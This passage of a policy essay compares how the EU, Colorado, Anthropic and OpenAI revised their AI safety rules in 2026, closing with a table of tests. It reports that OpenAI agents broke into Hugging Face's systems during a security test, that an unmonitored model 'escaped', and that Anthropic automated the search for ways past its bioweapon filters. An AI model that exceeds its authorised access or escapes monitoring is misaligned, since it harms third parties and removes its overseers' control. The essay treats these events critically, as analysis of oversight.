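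Williams and Freund argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei, now does so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. Such a law would also bind competitors, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not binding itself. The company also plans to publish its own policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

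Nobody can safely test a promise to pause by keeping it for some dangerous models and breaking it for others. But Anthropic could state, for each new model, whether version 2.2 would have required a pause. Its risk reports already partly do this, because they must discuss whether the company meets its stricter recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic used to rely partly on paying outsiders who found ways around its safeguards. It then built an automated system to do the same work and compared the two methods on its biological weapons filters, using payment programmes that ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' results. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the standard for success months before the comparison began.

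### OpenAI's stricter rules after an attack

OpenAI tightened its rules under pressure. In July 2026, during a security test, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on handling dangerous models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks.

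OpenAI's most capable training runs now need closer monitoring, which takes about 20% more computing power. This is a substantial change, because a company with a fixed amount of computing power can do about 17% less training if it adds this monitoring. The change also clearly addresses a gap, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

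OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had shown how urgent they were. It pointed instead to Astra, another unreleased model, which may have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The existing framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at that level, as Fortune (2026) reports. The pause, unlike the new monitoring rule, therefore followed a condition OpenAI had written down beforehand.

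Critics think OpenAI's bigger problem was failing to follow its existing rules. Safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. The agents in the July attack reportedly operated on their own for days, which Fortune (2026) observes seems to meet that condition. If the critics are right, a better framework won't help unless someone can make OpenAI follow it.

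The timing was also poor by the second test. OpenAI announced the changes before finishing its formal review of the attack, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Its technical report appeared eight days later. Acting first was reasonable in an emergency, because waiting would have left powerful models unmonitored. But it makes a later check more important, and in August it was unclear whether the emergency measures would become permanent. OpenAI was still writing the new framework, so these judgments apply only to what it had announced by then.

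OpenAI's earlier changes had gone the other way. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in April 2025 that it might release a model with a critical level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Commercial pressure and public alarm can lead a company to revise the same document in opposite directions within 16 months.

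A stricter rule needs the same tests as a looser one, because public alarm can also produce a rule that makes people less safe. Suppose a newspaper reports that the benefits agency's AI wrongly stopped a disabled man's payments, and the minister orders reviewers to check every claim again. If the reviewers are still weak, wrong decisions will rise from 4,010 to 5,850 a year. The minister will look careful, and the newspaper will never report on most of the people harmed by the additional mistakes.

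### The four revisions compared

A revision can be both politically driven and correct. Even if the Commission wanted to please industry or the American government, companies lacked the guidance they needed. Colorado's lighter law may protect people better than one the attorney general would not enforce. An honest reviser with good evidence can also choose a worse rule.

Motives matter mainly because a reviser who gave way to pressure once may do so again. A revision that does badly on the tests therefore deserves an early review date and an outside evaluator. In the table, "unclear" means that the public documents and reports discussed above are not enough to answer the question.

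| Test | EU AI Act | Colorado | Anthropic | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a recorded condition change? | Partly: guidance missed its legal deadline | No: the law had never applied | No for competition; partly for unclear thresholds | Probably for the pause; no for the new monitoring |
| Was the evidence published first? | Partly: the Commission gave its reasons eight months earlier | Unclear: a committee reported first, but no results existed | Partly: doubts about one threshold appeared two weeks earlier | No: the report on the attack came later |
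| Does the change address what failed? | Partly: it gives time for standards but also eases other duties | Nothing had failed in use | Partly: it lowers the cost of acting alone but leaves thresholds uncertain | Yes for missing monitoring; unclear for compliance |
| Would opposite evidence have moved the rule the other way? | No for the start dates, which are fixed | Unclear | In principle, but Anthropic judges the evidence | Unclear |
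| What protects people in the interim? | Data-protection law and the Act's existing bans | Older state and federal laws | Existing safeguards | The pause and closer monitoring |
| Can the change be reversed? | Yes, by a new law, but some systems may stay exempt | Yes, by a new law, but evidence will be missing | Yes, by the board | Yes, by OpenAI alone |
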